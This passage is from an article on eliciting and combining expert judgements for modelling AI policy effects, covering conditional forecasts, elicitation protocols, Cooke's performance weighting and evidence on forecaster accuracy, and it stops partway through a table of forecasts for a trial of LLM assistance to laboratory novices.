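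Medical researchers use a shorter checklist called PICO, for population, intervention, comparator and outcome. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to settle all four before writing any questions, and to have two independent specialists review the wording. EFSA suggests a pilot with three to five people who did not help to write the survey. Its sample form checks whether they find the questions easy to understand, but people can find a question easy and still misread it. Researchers would learn more by asking each person what they assumed and comparing the answers.

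### A forecast given the law is not the effect of the law

Strictly, the question "What is the chance of a major cyberattack in 2029 if Congress passes an audit law?" calls for a conditional forecast, which is the chance of an attack in the futures where Congress passes the law. It sounds like a question about the law's effect, but those futures may differ from the others in ways that the law did not cause, as with the Metaculus forecasts about AI hardware. For example, legislators often act after a disaster, when the danger is already high.

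The table below uses invented numbers and divides 10,000 possible futures by whether a disaster happens before Congress votes. In both rows, the law halves the risk of a later attack.

| | Futures with the law | Later attacks | Futures without the law | Later attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster before the vote | 1,600 | 80 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| No disaster | 800 | 8 (1%) | 7,200 | 144 (2%) |
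| **All futures** | **2,400** | **88 (3.7%)** | **7,600** | **184 (2.4%)** |

An expert who believes these numbers should forecast a 3.7% risk if the law passes and 2.4% if it doesn't. A modeller who subtracts one from the other will conclude that the law raises the risk by 1.3 percentage points. But there would be 180 attacks if the law applied in all 10,000 futures and 360 if it applied in none, so the law lowers the risk from 3.6% to 1.8%. The difference between the conditional forecasts has the wrong sign because two-thirds of the futures with the law follow a disaster, compared with about 5% of those without it.

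Statisticians write the conditional forecast as P(attack | law), which is 3.7% in the table, and the risk if someone imposes the law as P(attack | do(law)), which is 1.8%. The blogger Dynomight gives a medical example of the difference in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D lowers the risk of death only a little, if at all.

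Dynomight criticizes futarchy, a proposal to choose policies by comparing bets on what will happen under each option. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 blog post, had already described how this could lead a society to choose the wrong policy. For example, a society that relied on the forecasts in the table would reject a law that halves the risk.

Asking only about what happens after the law passes ensures that the later attack didn't cause the law, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the law's passage may still reveal something about the world. Dynomight points out that if a president declares a no-fly zone over a war, forecasters will infer that the president is in an aggressive mood and may take other risks. The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed futarchy, acknowledged in 2013 that decision-makers' hidden information can distort these estimates. In reply to Dynomight,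 he argued that the bets and the decision should use the same kind of probability, but he took no position on which kind.

A gap between two conditional forecasts can also overstate a real effect. In *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal*, the blogger philh imagines a law that is equally likely to raise the chance of some event by 3 or 5 percentage points. The president commissions a study to find out which, and signs the law only if it is 5. If the chance without the law is 5%, the forecast with the law is 10%, a gap of 5 points, but the average effect of imposing the law is 4 points.

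A conditional forecast is still the right answer to some questions. An insurer pricing a policy that begins only if the audit law passes would want to know the 3.7%. A modeller deciding whether to recommend the law needs the effect, and could ask for it like this:

> Suppose Congress has approved the audit law, and a lottery on 1 January 2028 will decide whether it takes effect. How many hospitals would turn away ambulances in 2029 if the lottery put the law into force, and how many would if it did not?

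The lottery works like random assignment in a trial. Because chance decides whether the law takes effect, the expert can infer nothing else about the world from the fact that it did.

Experts who find the lottery distracting can instead answer for each history separately. The elicitor asks for the risk with and without the law, first assuming there has been a disaster and then assuming there hasn't. In the table, the law lowers the risk by 5 points after a disaster and by 1 point otherwise. Weighting these effects by the overall chance of each history, 20% and 80%, gives the correct average of 1.8 points.

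The question should not include "assuming everything else stays the same", because the law's effect includes any responses by companies, such as hiring more security staff or moving abroad. The expert should still hold fixed whatever happened before the law took effect.

### Two levels or one change?

The lottery question asks for two levels, the outcome with the law and the outcome without it, but the elicitor could instead ask directly for the change. Jiang and colleagues prefer two levels because doctors see how patients fare, whereas measures of effect such as odds ratios are more abstract. They suggest wording such as "Out of 20 patients you see", which fits a doctor's everyday experience.

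They also warn that experts will probably base one answer on the other, so the modeller can't treat the two as independent. Suppose an expert thinks cyberattacks will close either 2% or 10% of hospitals without a security rule, with equal probability, and that the rule would halve either figure, to 1% or 5%. A model that draws the two levels independently will pair 2% without the rule and 5% with it a quarter of the time. In those draws, the rule seems to more than double the closures. The average reduction is still 3 percentage points, but the average *relative* reduction falls from 50% to 10%.

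*Elicitation of expert prior opinion to design the BARJDM trial* describes the opposite choice, for a trial comparing two drugs for a rare childhood disease. The researchers asked experts to estimate the success rate on the standard drug and the odds ratio between the two drugs, because they could treat those answers as independent.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. An odds ratio of 0.5 lowers a 2% risk to about 1%, but it lowers a 60% risk to about 43%, not 30%. Experts who read it as "half the risk" would be wrong about common events. Bojke and colleagues advise against asking for ratios directly. Of the 16 elicitation guidelines they reviewed, five allow only quantities that someone could in principle observe, while three accept model parameters such as odds ratios if the experts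 understand them.

The elicitor can avoid this disagreement by fixing the baseline. They ask, "Suppose that 2% of hospitals would close without the rule. What share would close with it?" and then repeat the question with a baseline of 10%. The expert only has to think about levels, and the answers show how the effect depends on the baseline.

The PINCER trial, which tested whether pharmacists could reduce medication errors in general practice, used a version of this method. In *Bayesian Cohort and Cross-Sectional Analyses of the PINCER Trial*, the experts saw the estimated baseline error rate and then gave the relative change they expected in each group. Asking about the control group was sensible because errors might fall there too. If errors fell by 10% in the control group and 50% in the pharmacist group, the pharmacists would have prevented about 44% of the errors that would otherwise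 have happened (0.4 ÷ 0.9). The experts read on the form that the trial was designed to detect these two reductions, which may have influenced their answers.

### Percentage points or a share of the risk?

Two experts could agree that a policy would lower a risk by half a percentage point but disagree about both the baseline risk and the policy's relative effect. One might think the risk is 1% and the policy would halve it, while the other thinks the risk is 10% and the policy would remove a twentieth of it. If new evidence later puts the risk at 4%, the first expert's view implies a reduction of 2 percentage points and the second's implies 0.2. Asking for the baseline and the relative reduction separately would have revealed the disagreement.

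Relative reductions are usually easier to apply to a new baseline, but this depends on how the policy works. A filter that blocks 30% of malicious requests prevents more attacks when there are more requests. Closing a marketplace that supplies the tools for 30 attacks a year prevents about 30, whether the yearly total would otherwise be 100 or 1,000. Asking the expert to estimate the effect at two baselines helps show which kind of policy they have in mind.

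The form should also let experts say that a policy would make things worse. In the PINCER study, the experts first gave the direction of the change, which let the researchers check it against the later numbers. When experts may be too hopeful, the elicitor can first ask how likely the policy is to have any benefit, and then how large the benefit would be if it has one. An expert who sees a 60% chance that audits help, and expects a 20% reduction if they do, expects a 12% reduction overall, assuming audits otherwise have no effect.

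Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, recommend asking for frequencies instead of probabilities where possible. The answer to "Out of 100 models with a serious flaw, how many would an auditor catch?" is a number that someone could count, and the expert can give a range for it. The probability of a single war or pandemic is harder to ask about, because there is no group of cases to count and the probability already expresses the expert's uncertainty.

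Established protocols differ on whether an elicitor should ask for a range around such a probability. The advice in Roger Cooke's Classical Model is not to, while users of the IDEA and SHELF protocols argue that thinking about bounds improves the best estimate. Hanea and colleagues call that argument sensible but insufficiently tested, and suggest asking for the bounds but using only the best estimate in calculations.

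### Splitting the effect into steps

Jiang and colleagues advise asking doctors only about the standard treatment when they have no experience of the new one. Applied strictly, that advice would rule out most questions about AI policy, because nobody has seen the effect of a new AI law. Splitting the effect into steps can make some questions answerable, since people may have experience of some of the steps.

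For the audit law, the chain might look like this:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Share of the risk that comes from models whose developers comply | 70% |
| Share of that risk due to flaws that auditors find | 60% |
| Share of the risk from those flaws that companies remove | 80% |
| Share of the attacks prevented that attackers don't carry out some other way | 50% |
| **Relative reduction in risk** | **17%** |

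Different experts can estimate different rows. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* describes a study in which geneticists judged the accuracy of a genetic test and cardiologists judged how the disease would progress. Here, auditors could estimate the second row and people who study cybercrime the fourth.

Whether the estimate should include the chance of adoption depends on the decision it will inform. A legislator choosing how to vote needs an estimate of the law's effect if it passes. Someone deciding whether to fund a campaign for the law also needs to know how much the campaign would raise the law's chance of passing, and should multiply that increase by the law's effect.

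Multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. If all four true values were 20% higher than the estimates in the table, the true reduction would be about 35%, more than double the calculated reduction. If each estimate were typically off by a factor of 1.2 but in unrelated directions, the errors would partly cancel, and the calculated reduction would typically be off by a factor of about 1.4. A single optimistic expert who fills in every row is more likely to make errors that all go in the same direction.

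The estimate for each step must also be conditional on the steps before it. Suppose half of all flaws are simple, and that auditors find 90% of these and companies fix 90% of those found. For the other half, which are deep, both figures are 30%. Across all flaws, the average chance of detection is 60%, and so is the average chance that a company would fix a flaw it knew about. Multiplying these gives 36%, but the audits would actually remove 45% of the flaws (half of 81% plus half of 9%). The elicitor can avoid this error by asking what share of *detected* flaws companies would fix. That share is 75%, and multiplying it by the 60% detection rate gives 45%.

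Dependence can also make the simple product too high. Suppose a strict law would remove 40% of a risk but has a 20% chance of passing, while a weak version would remove 10% and has a 60% chance. If Congress is equally likely to consider either version, multiplying the average chance by the average effect gives an expected reduction of 10% (0.4 × 25%). The correct answer is 7%, because the version that is more likely to pass does less.

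Most elicitation guidelines that discuss splitting a quantity into simpler parts support it. Bojke and colleagues recommend it where the parts fit the experts' intuition better, though they found little empirical evidence for most advice of this kind. A chain can also omit one of the ways a policy has an effect. The one above doesn't count flaws that the law leads companies to fix before the auditor arrives, or dangerous models that it leads them not to build. It is therefore worth also asking the expert to estimate the overall effect and explain any large gap between the two answers.

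If a study of a similar policy exists, experts can start from its result and estimate how much of the effect would carry over. *Using Expert Elicitation to Adjust Published Intervention Effects* reports that clinicians did this for their local health service, after reviewing possible biases in the original research and differences in patients and quality of care. For the audit law, experts could fill in one row of the chain by adjusting an estimate of how many flaws existing security audits find.

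Every extra row takes experts' time. Hanea and colleagues cite advice that about 20 questions a day is reasonable, though they know of no study measuring how the number of questions affects answer quality. At that rate, a panel could estimate a four-step chain for five policies in a day, with no time left to estimate the overall effects.

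## How are judgements collected, and how are several experts combined?

After settling the questions, an elicitor needs to choose the experts, collect their estimates and combine them into one input for a model. The established protocols agree on most of the early steps but differ on whether experts should talk to each other and whose answers should count most. Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment large enough to show which protocol works best, so the choice depends mostly on evidence about the separate steps.

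### From recruiting experts to recording their reasons

Hanea and colleagues cite research that found no correlation between people's credentials or peer recommendations and the quality of their judgements about uncertain facts. They advise recruiting people who differ in knowledge, age, experience and gender, in the hope that they will think differently. In practice, researchers often choose experts for convenience. In the health studies in *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, they typically recruited their own collaborators or people whom colleagues recommended.

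The people who know most about a policy often have a stake in it. In one of those health studies, researchers looked for experts who had not helped to develop the product. Applied to AI safeguards, that rule would exclude many of the engineers who have seen them fail. An elicitor could let those engineers present evidence to the panel without giving estimates. Those who do give estimates should first declare their employer, funding and public positions on the policy, so that readers can check whether the estimates match their interests.

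Next, the elicitor sends the experts a dossier of the existing evidence. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (Morgan, Wason and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 publications on eliciting treatment effects for clinical trials, 22 of which reported training or preparing the experts. Going through the dossier at a meeting lets experts ask questions and point out missing studies. Some researchers worry that experts will treat the elicitation as a test and try to match the published results. One team therefore told its experts that it wanted their own opinions, which might differ from the evidence for many reasons.

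Experts then practise on questions whose answers the elicitor can reveal, drawn from their own field or from a neutral topic such as sport or the weather. Most protocols recommend practice, but Hanea and colleagues found no formal study, apart from some work with undergraduates, showing that training and feedback improve experts' judgements in a structured protocol.

Experts should make their first real estimates privately, so that nobody simply follows the most senior or confident person. They can give quantiles or use "chips and bins". In this method, the elicitor divides the possible values into as many as 20 intervals, and the expert distributes a fixed number of chips among them. If an expert puts 5 of 20 chips on a relative reduction of 10–15%, they think there is a 25% chance that the true value is in that interval. The format can affect the answer. In one pilot, asking for the probabilities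 of six intervals produced very narrow distributions. In another study, using four intervals produced wider distributions than chips and bins did.

In most protocols, experts then see each other's estimates and reasons, and can revise their own. For example, an expert who expects a security rule to prevent half of all attacks may not have considered that attackers could switch to a foreign AI model. Discussion can also reveal that two experts have read the question differently.

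In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues tested the effect of discussion in a forecasting tournament with 150 participants and 155 questions about world events. Most people who changed their answers moved towards what happened. However, no control group answered twice without a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question again. Participants also narrowed their ranges after the discussion.

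The elicitor then fits a distribution to each expert's answers. Suppose Expert A gives a median relative reduction of 10% for the rule, with a 5% quantile of 5% and a 95% quantile of 20%. A lognormal curve, which has a longer tail above the median than below it, matches all three numbers and leaves a 1% chance that the reduction exceeds 27%. Spreading the top 5% of the probability evenly between 20% and 100% matches them equally well, but leaves a 1% chance that the reduction exceeds 84%. The fitted curve therefore adds beliefs the expert never stated. The elicitor can easily catch this by showing the expert the curve and asking whether they agree with its tails. The lognormal also rules out negative values, so it can't represent the views of an expert who thinks the rule might backfire.

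Finally, the elicitor records each person's estimates before and after discussion, along with their reasons. If a study later shows that attackers rarely switch models, a modeller can see which estimates were based on the assumption that they would. Many reports omit these records. Soares and colleagues report that, in the review of company submissions to England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, only four appraisals included details such as questionnaires or transcripts.

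### Four protocols

| Step | SHELF | Delphi | IDEA | Cooke's classical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | Private | Private | Private | Private |
| Contact between experts | Discussion with a facilitator | Anonymous feedback only | Discussion with a facilitator | None needed |
| Final estimates | One distribution from the group | Private, after one or more rounds of feedback | Private, after discussion | The first estimates |
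| Combining | Agreement | Agreement or an average | Average, with equal or unequal weights | Average, weighted by test scores |

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a facilitator explores why the experts' private estimates differ and tries to get the group to agree on one distribution. If the experts still disagree, the facilitator asks how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views after hearing the discussion. More than half of the publications that Morgan and colleagues reviewed used some version of SHELF.

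The method relies heavily on the facilitator, and the pressure to agree can make the final range too narrow. Groups can also agree on impossible estimates. In a pilot study of wound treatment, a consensus discussion produced a median healing time longer than the time by which 70% of patients would have healed.

Delphi avoids group pressure by keeping experts apart and showing them only a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. Researchers have counted anything from 51% to 80% agreement as consensus. The European Food Safety Authority's version averages the experts' distributions after a fixed number of rounds, without requiring consensus. Experts' answers tend to converge between rounds, but Hanea, McBride and colleagues point out that this doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Convergence seems to help more when the feedback includes experts' reasons as well as their numbers.

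IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines a SHELF-style discussion with private final answers. Experts answer each question in four steps, giving their lower and upper limits before their best estimate. In one study, doctors estimated how likely children with bronchiolitis were to need hospital admission under each of two treatments. They gave private estimates online, discussed an anonymous display of everyone's answers, and then estimated again. The researchers weighted the doctors' estimates equally.

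For an AI policy panel, IDEA is probably the best default. The experts will often have different things in mind, so they need to talk, but a modeller also needs to know how much they still disagree afterwards. Soares and colleagues warn that consensus methods may be less suitable when funders are deciding whether to pay for more research, because those methods can hide the disagreement that the research would resolve.

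Only Cooke's model requires a test of the experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) compared it with SHELF using three experts. The SHELF group's judgement was better than any of the three initial estimates, but three experts are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### Averaging two experts who disagree

Suppose Expert B gives a median reduction of 50% for the same security rule, with a 90% range of 30% to 70%. Expert A's median was 10%, with a 90% range of 5% to 20%. The modeller could average their quantiles, in this case the two medians, the two lower limits and the two upper limits. Alternatively, the modeller could average their probability distributions, which is like tossing a coin to choose an expert and then drawing a value from that expert's distribution. The table uses a lognormal curve for A and a normal (bell-shaped)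 curve for B.

| | Median | 90% range | Mean | Chance that the reduction is below 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10% | 5% to 20% | 11% | 83% |
| Expert B | 50% | 30% to 70% | 50% | Under 1% |
| Average of quantiles | 30% | 17.5% to 45% | 30% | 2% |
| Average of distributions | 24% | 6% to 66% | 30% | 42% |

Averaging the quantiles hides the disagreement. The result looks like the opinion of one moderately confident person who expects a reduction of about 30%, but A thinks 30% is far too high and B thinks it is almost certainly too low. If the two experts are equally likely to be right, the averaged 90% range has only about a 21% chance of containing the true value.

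Averaging the distributions keeps both peaks, one near 10% and one near 50%, but reporting only the median and range hides them. The median of 24% falls between the peaks, and the combined distribution gives only a 4% chance that the reduction is between 20% and 30%.

Averaging quantiles and averaging distributions give the same mean, so the choice between them doesn't always matter. In the earlier example of a 2% yearly risk of a $10 billion attack, with the rule reaching 80% of the risk, the expected benefit is about $49 million a year with either method. But if the rule costs $24 million a year, it must remove at least 15% of the risk it reaches to break even. The chance that it removes less than that is 2% if the modeller averages quantiles and 42% if they average distributions.

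In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) call averaging quantiles "a very common and rather severe mistake". In their example, two experts give 90% ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as each expert's range and overlaps with neither.

Real panels show the same problem. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that the averaged quantiles fitted the true values too badly to be plausibly explained by chance, at the 5% level, in 18 of 33 studies, and that averaging the distributions with equal weights failed the same test in only one. Other researchers have nevertheless suggested that averaging quantiles may work better.

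A third rule, geometric pooling, multiplies the two experts' densities together, takes the square root and rescales the result. This favours values that both experts consider possible. A's and B's distributions hardly overlap, so the result would depend mainly on their tails, which came from the fitted curves and not from the experts.

None of these rules shows why the experts disagree. If expert A expects attackers to switch to other models and expert B hasn't thought of it, they should discuss that before their estimates are averaged. If they still disagree, the modeller can run the model once with each expert's distribution. Hanea and colleagues note that some researchers prefer to give decision-makers the separate estimates when experts belong to rival schools of thought.

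### How Cooke's model scores experts

Roger Cooke's classical model also averages distributions, but gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The test consists of seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn but the experts don't. For each question, an expert usually gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

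The calibration score measures how well the true values fit this pattern. For N seed questions, the analyst calculates

**T = 2N × Σ s ln(s ÷ p)**

where s is the share of true values that fell in a bin, p is the share that should have, and Σ means adding up the four bins. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means a good fit, and a score near 0 means that luck is a poor explanation for the errors.

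An expert could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst sets a background range of possible answers and calculates

**information = Σ p ln(p ÷ r)**

where r is the share of the background range that the bin covers. Narrower distributions score higher. The analyst averages this over the questions and multiplies it by the calibration score to get the expert's weight.

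In this example, three experts answer ten seed questions, each with a background range of 0 to 100. All three give a median of 50 to every question, but their ranges differ in width.

| Expert | 90% range | True values in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20 to 80 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 59.9% |
| D | 35 to 65 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 38.6% |
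| E | 45 to 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 1.5% |

E gives the most informative answers but gets almost no weight, because only four of the ten true values fell inside E's ranges. Calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands within a panel, while information scores vary much less. Narrow ranges can still add some weight, and D gets more than a third of the total even though four of the ten true values fell outside D's ranges.

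The standard version also gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off. The software chooses the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions. This often leaves one or two experts with nearly all the weight.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

Early comparisons by Cooke and Louis Goossens favoured performance weights, but they used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the results, and they judged the results by Cooke's own score. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes both criticisms. A fair test needs questions that didn't affect the weights.

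The decision analyst Robert Clemen tested performance weights by removing one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights and predicting the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) instead split the seed questions of 13 studies in half and used the weights from each half to predict the answers in the other. Performance weights beat equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

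Cooke argued that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and the other says 20%, and each is weighted in proportion to how well their forecast fits the tosses. With all the tosses included, the weights are equal and the combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert's weight four times the second's, so the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head does the same to the forecast for that head, so the combined forecast always underestimates the chance of the result that was removed.

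Later tests set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and checked them on the rest, averaging the results over every possible split. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 26 of 33 studies in a 2017 analysis, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues added newer studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would occur by chance about twice in ten million.

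But the score on which performance weights won is calibration multiplied by information, and they did worse on calibration, averaging 0.43 on new questions compared with 0.54 for equal weights. They won because their distributions were narrower. Narrower distributions may help a modeller who wants a single best guess, but one who is testing whether a policy could fail should worry more about a range that is too narrow.

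Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, used a different measure, which rewards quantiles close to the true value. In simulations with eight experts and 20 seed questions, performance weights without a cut-off had errors 13–19% lower than equal weights on new questions. With the optimised cut-off, the gain mostly disappeared. This suggests that giving weak experts less weight is better than relying on one or two top performers, although simulated experts may not behave like real ones. In the forecasting tournament, performance weights brought only a slight, statistically insignificant improvement.

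Critics also doubt that experts differ consistently enough for a test to identify the good ones. Cooke and colleagues checked this by shuffling the answers to each seed question among the members of a panel. If differences between experts were due to luck, real panels should look like shuffled ones. In 20 of 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. By their estimate, luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of panels. The test shows that experts' skill carries over from one seed question to another, but not that it carries over to the questions that matter.

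A deeper disagreement is about what counts as a good expert. In an example from Cooke, two forecasters each give the chance of rain on 1,000 days. When the first says 15%, it rains 15% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability they give. The second uses each probability as often as the first does, but it always rains when they say more than 50% and never when they say less. The first is perfectly calibrated, but the second gets a better quadratic score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy. Cooke wants a method that rates the first more highly, though someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would prefer the second.

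### Why AI policy lacks good seed questions

Performance weights are useful only if the seed questions resemble the real ones. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal seed question as one whose answer is not yet known but will be later. In some fields, old data work nearly as well. A study of future antibiotic resistance used ten seed questions about the same resistance rates in earlier periods.

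Even an untried policy can have usable seed questions. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, a facilitator wrote them from past changes in food prices, then asked experts about prices after Brexit. The seed questions tested the experts' ability to predict prices, not their ability to estimate Brexit's effect on prices. An AI panel could similarly predict the number of cyberattacks on hospitals next quarter. This would help identify who estimates baselines well, but an expert on cybercrime trends could still know very little about what an audit law would do.

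Judgements of effects can only be tested against measured effects, which are scarce in AI policy and more common in medicine. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* applied Cooke's model to treatments for obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury, by asking experts about observable quantities, such as the rate of long-term disability in a given group of patients.

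For AI, the best candidates are probably laboratory tests of safeguards that are finished but not yet published, though these cover only one step of a policy's effect. Evaluations of older security laws cover the other steps too, but the experts may already know the results. Hanea and colleagues note that researchers still know little about how well experts can apply their knowledge to neighbouring fields.

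There may also be too few questions. Clemen suggested that Cooke's model probably needs more than ten. With five, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth just 60% of the time still has about a one in three chance of capturing at least four of the answers.

Experts' errors on questions about AI are also likely to be linked. If a new model is much more capable than anyone expected, the answers to several seed questions could fall above every expert's range at once. The usual calibration score counts each miss as separate evidence against the expert. Calleo re-analysed three studies of political violence, conflict and oil markets whose seed questions covered the same quantities in different regions and periods. By the main estimates, 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the number depended on how Calleo modelled the connections between questions.

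An AI policy panel should therefore usually start with equal weights. A few seed questions are still useful for checking whether the panel's combined ranges are much too narrow, even if they are too few to rank its members.

### How many experts are enough?

According to Hanea and colleagues, simulations and experiments suggest that 5 to 12 experts are enough for a fairly stable equal-weight average. One unusual answer can easily move the average of a smaller group, and adding experts beyond 12 usually changes little. Current advice for SHELF, IDEA and Cooke's model is to use 4 to 10 experts, and to recruit a few extra in case some drop out.

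These numbers assume that the experts don't all make the same mistake. Suppose each expert's estimate of a relative reduction is typically off by 10 percentage points. The table shows how far off their average typically is when their errors are independent, and when their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they trained in the same field or read the same studies.

| Experts | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
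|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 5 | 4.5 points | 7.7 points |
| 12 | 2.9 points | 7.4 points |
| 50 | 1.4 points | 7.1 points |

With correlated errors, the typical error never falls below 7.1 points, however many similar experts join. A large survey can therefore give a very precise average that is still far from the truth. One author in the review of health studies made the related point that narrow recruitment can amplify the biases of people who have all seen the same unrepresentative patients.

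A shared evidence dossier can also push the experts' estimates in the same direction. If its two main studies both exaggerate how well security rules work, everyone who reads it will tend to guess too high. The elicitor can ask each expert which studies their estimate relies on, to see how much independent evidence the panel has. Withholding the dossier isn't a good solution, because experts who don't know the evidence make other mistakes.

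It also helps to recruit from other fields. In the example with correlated errors, adding a sixth expert who is equally accurate but makes unrelated mistakes reduces the typical error from 7.7 to 6.7 points. Adding any number of people who think like the first five would reduce it by less.

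## How accurate are experts at predicting the size of an effect?

Averaging a panel's estimates doesn't remove an error that all its members share. To look for such errors, researchers record people's predictions before a study's results are known and later compare them with the measured effect. Social scientists have done this for dozens of studies, and biosecurity researchers have done it for a trial of whether AI helps novices in a laboratory.

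### Forecasts of a hundred studies

The Social Science Prediction Platform is a website where researchers ask people to forecast the results of their studies. Projects posted in 2024 included a national financial education campaign in Italy and messages encouraging households in southern Spain to save water. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed the platform's first 100 projects, which received 53,298 forecasts between 2020 and 2024. DellaVigna and Vivalt had results for 66 of the projects, which accounted for about 34,000 of the forecasts.

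On average, forecasters overestimated the effects, but their average forecast for each study was still a good guide to which treatments would have larger effects. Vivalt advises funders and policymakers to collect forecasts but shrink the predicted effects by about half. If a panel expects a training programme to raise earnings by 8%, a better estimate would be about 4%.

The average forecast was also much more accurate than a typical individual's. In an online discussion, Vivalt wrote that averaging reduced the mean squared error by about 60%, and that even five forecasts provide much of this benefit. This is because averaging five forecasts removes 80% of the squared error that is unrelated between forecasters. Most of the remaining 40% is presumably error that forecasters share, which averaging can't remove. Vivalt reports that a few small adjustments to the average reduced its mean squared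 error by about another 60%, which would leave about 16% of a single forecaster's.

Academics were more accurate than non-academics, but those who specialised in a study's field were no more accurate than other academics. A panel of motivated, regular forecasters did well, although repeat forecasters were not more accurate in general. People who forecast one study accurately tended to forecast others accurately, so an organiser can identify good forecasters by their record.

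People who said they were more confident gave less accurate forecasts. Because the platform tracks individuals over time, Vivalt could see that this came from people who were generally overconfident. Within one person's forecasts, the more confident ones were slightly more likely to be accurate. An organiser therefore shouldn't give more weight to the most confident expert on a panel, but can learn a little from which of their own answers each expert is most confident in.

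### Good rankings, bad sizes

Other tests seem to give conflicting results on whether experts can predict effects at all. In one large online experiment, nearly 10,000 people did a tedious typing task under 18 combinations of pay and encouragement. The organisers asked academic economists and psychologists to predict how hard people would work under most of these combinations. The average forecast was close to the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts.

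Yet behavioural scientists have also predicted the results of experiments no better, and often worse, than very simple rules, such as assuming that behavioural interventions have no effect. The scientists overestimated how well interventions would work and how often published findings would hold up in repeat experiments.

Both results are possible because a set of forecasts can rank interventions perfectly and still be less accurate than a guess of zero. Here is an invented example:

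| Intervention | True effect | Forecast | Error of forecast | Error of guessing zero | Error of half the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 points | 6 points | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 points | 10 points | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 6 points | 14 points | 8 | 6 | 1 |

A funder choosing one of three equally expensive interventions can use these forecasts as they are, because they correctly rank C first. A funder deciding whether C is worth its cost needs to know the size of its effect, and the forecast is more than twice the true effect. Halving the forecasts makes them much more accurate than guessing zero.

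A model also needs a baseline, and experts may add little to it if good historical data exist. *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* reports two tournaments in which teams of social scientists predicted trends such as political polarisation and life satisfaction. On average, their forecasts were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as the historical mean. The modeller could use such a model for the baseline and ask experts only about the effect.

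Experts do sometimes predict better than the general public. *We can never have enough of experts* (Klement) describes an experiment in which 127 economists and thousands of German households predicted what share of Germans would support more spending on schools. In one version of the survey, 77% supported it. Both groups' predictions were too low on average, but the economists came much closer. However, they were predicting public opinion, not the effects of the spending. The experiment also compared economists with the public, whereas the platform's result on field expertise compared specialists with other forecasters.

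### A trial of AI assistance in the laboratory

The trial closest to AI policy took place in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs helped people with little laboratory experience do work involved in making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The models' safety filters were off.

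Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols or technical help. The main outcome was the share who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a relatively safe virus that can't replicate by itself. The scientists who assessed the work didn't know which group each sample came from.

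Before the trial's results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The table shows the median forecasts that Parry and colleagues reported, along with the success rates the designers assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio |
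|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 | 2.1 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 | 2.0 |
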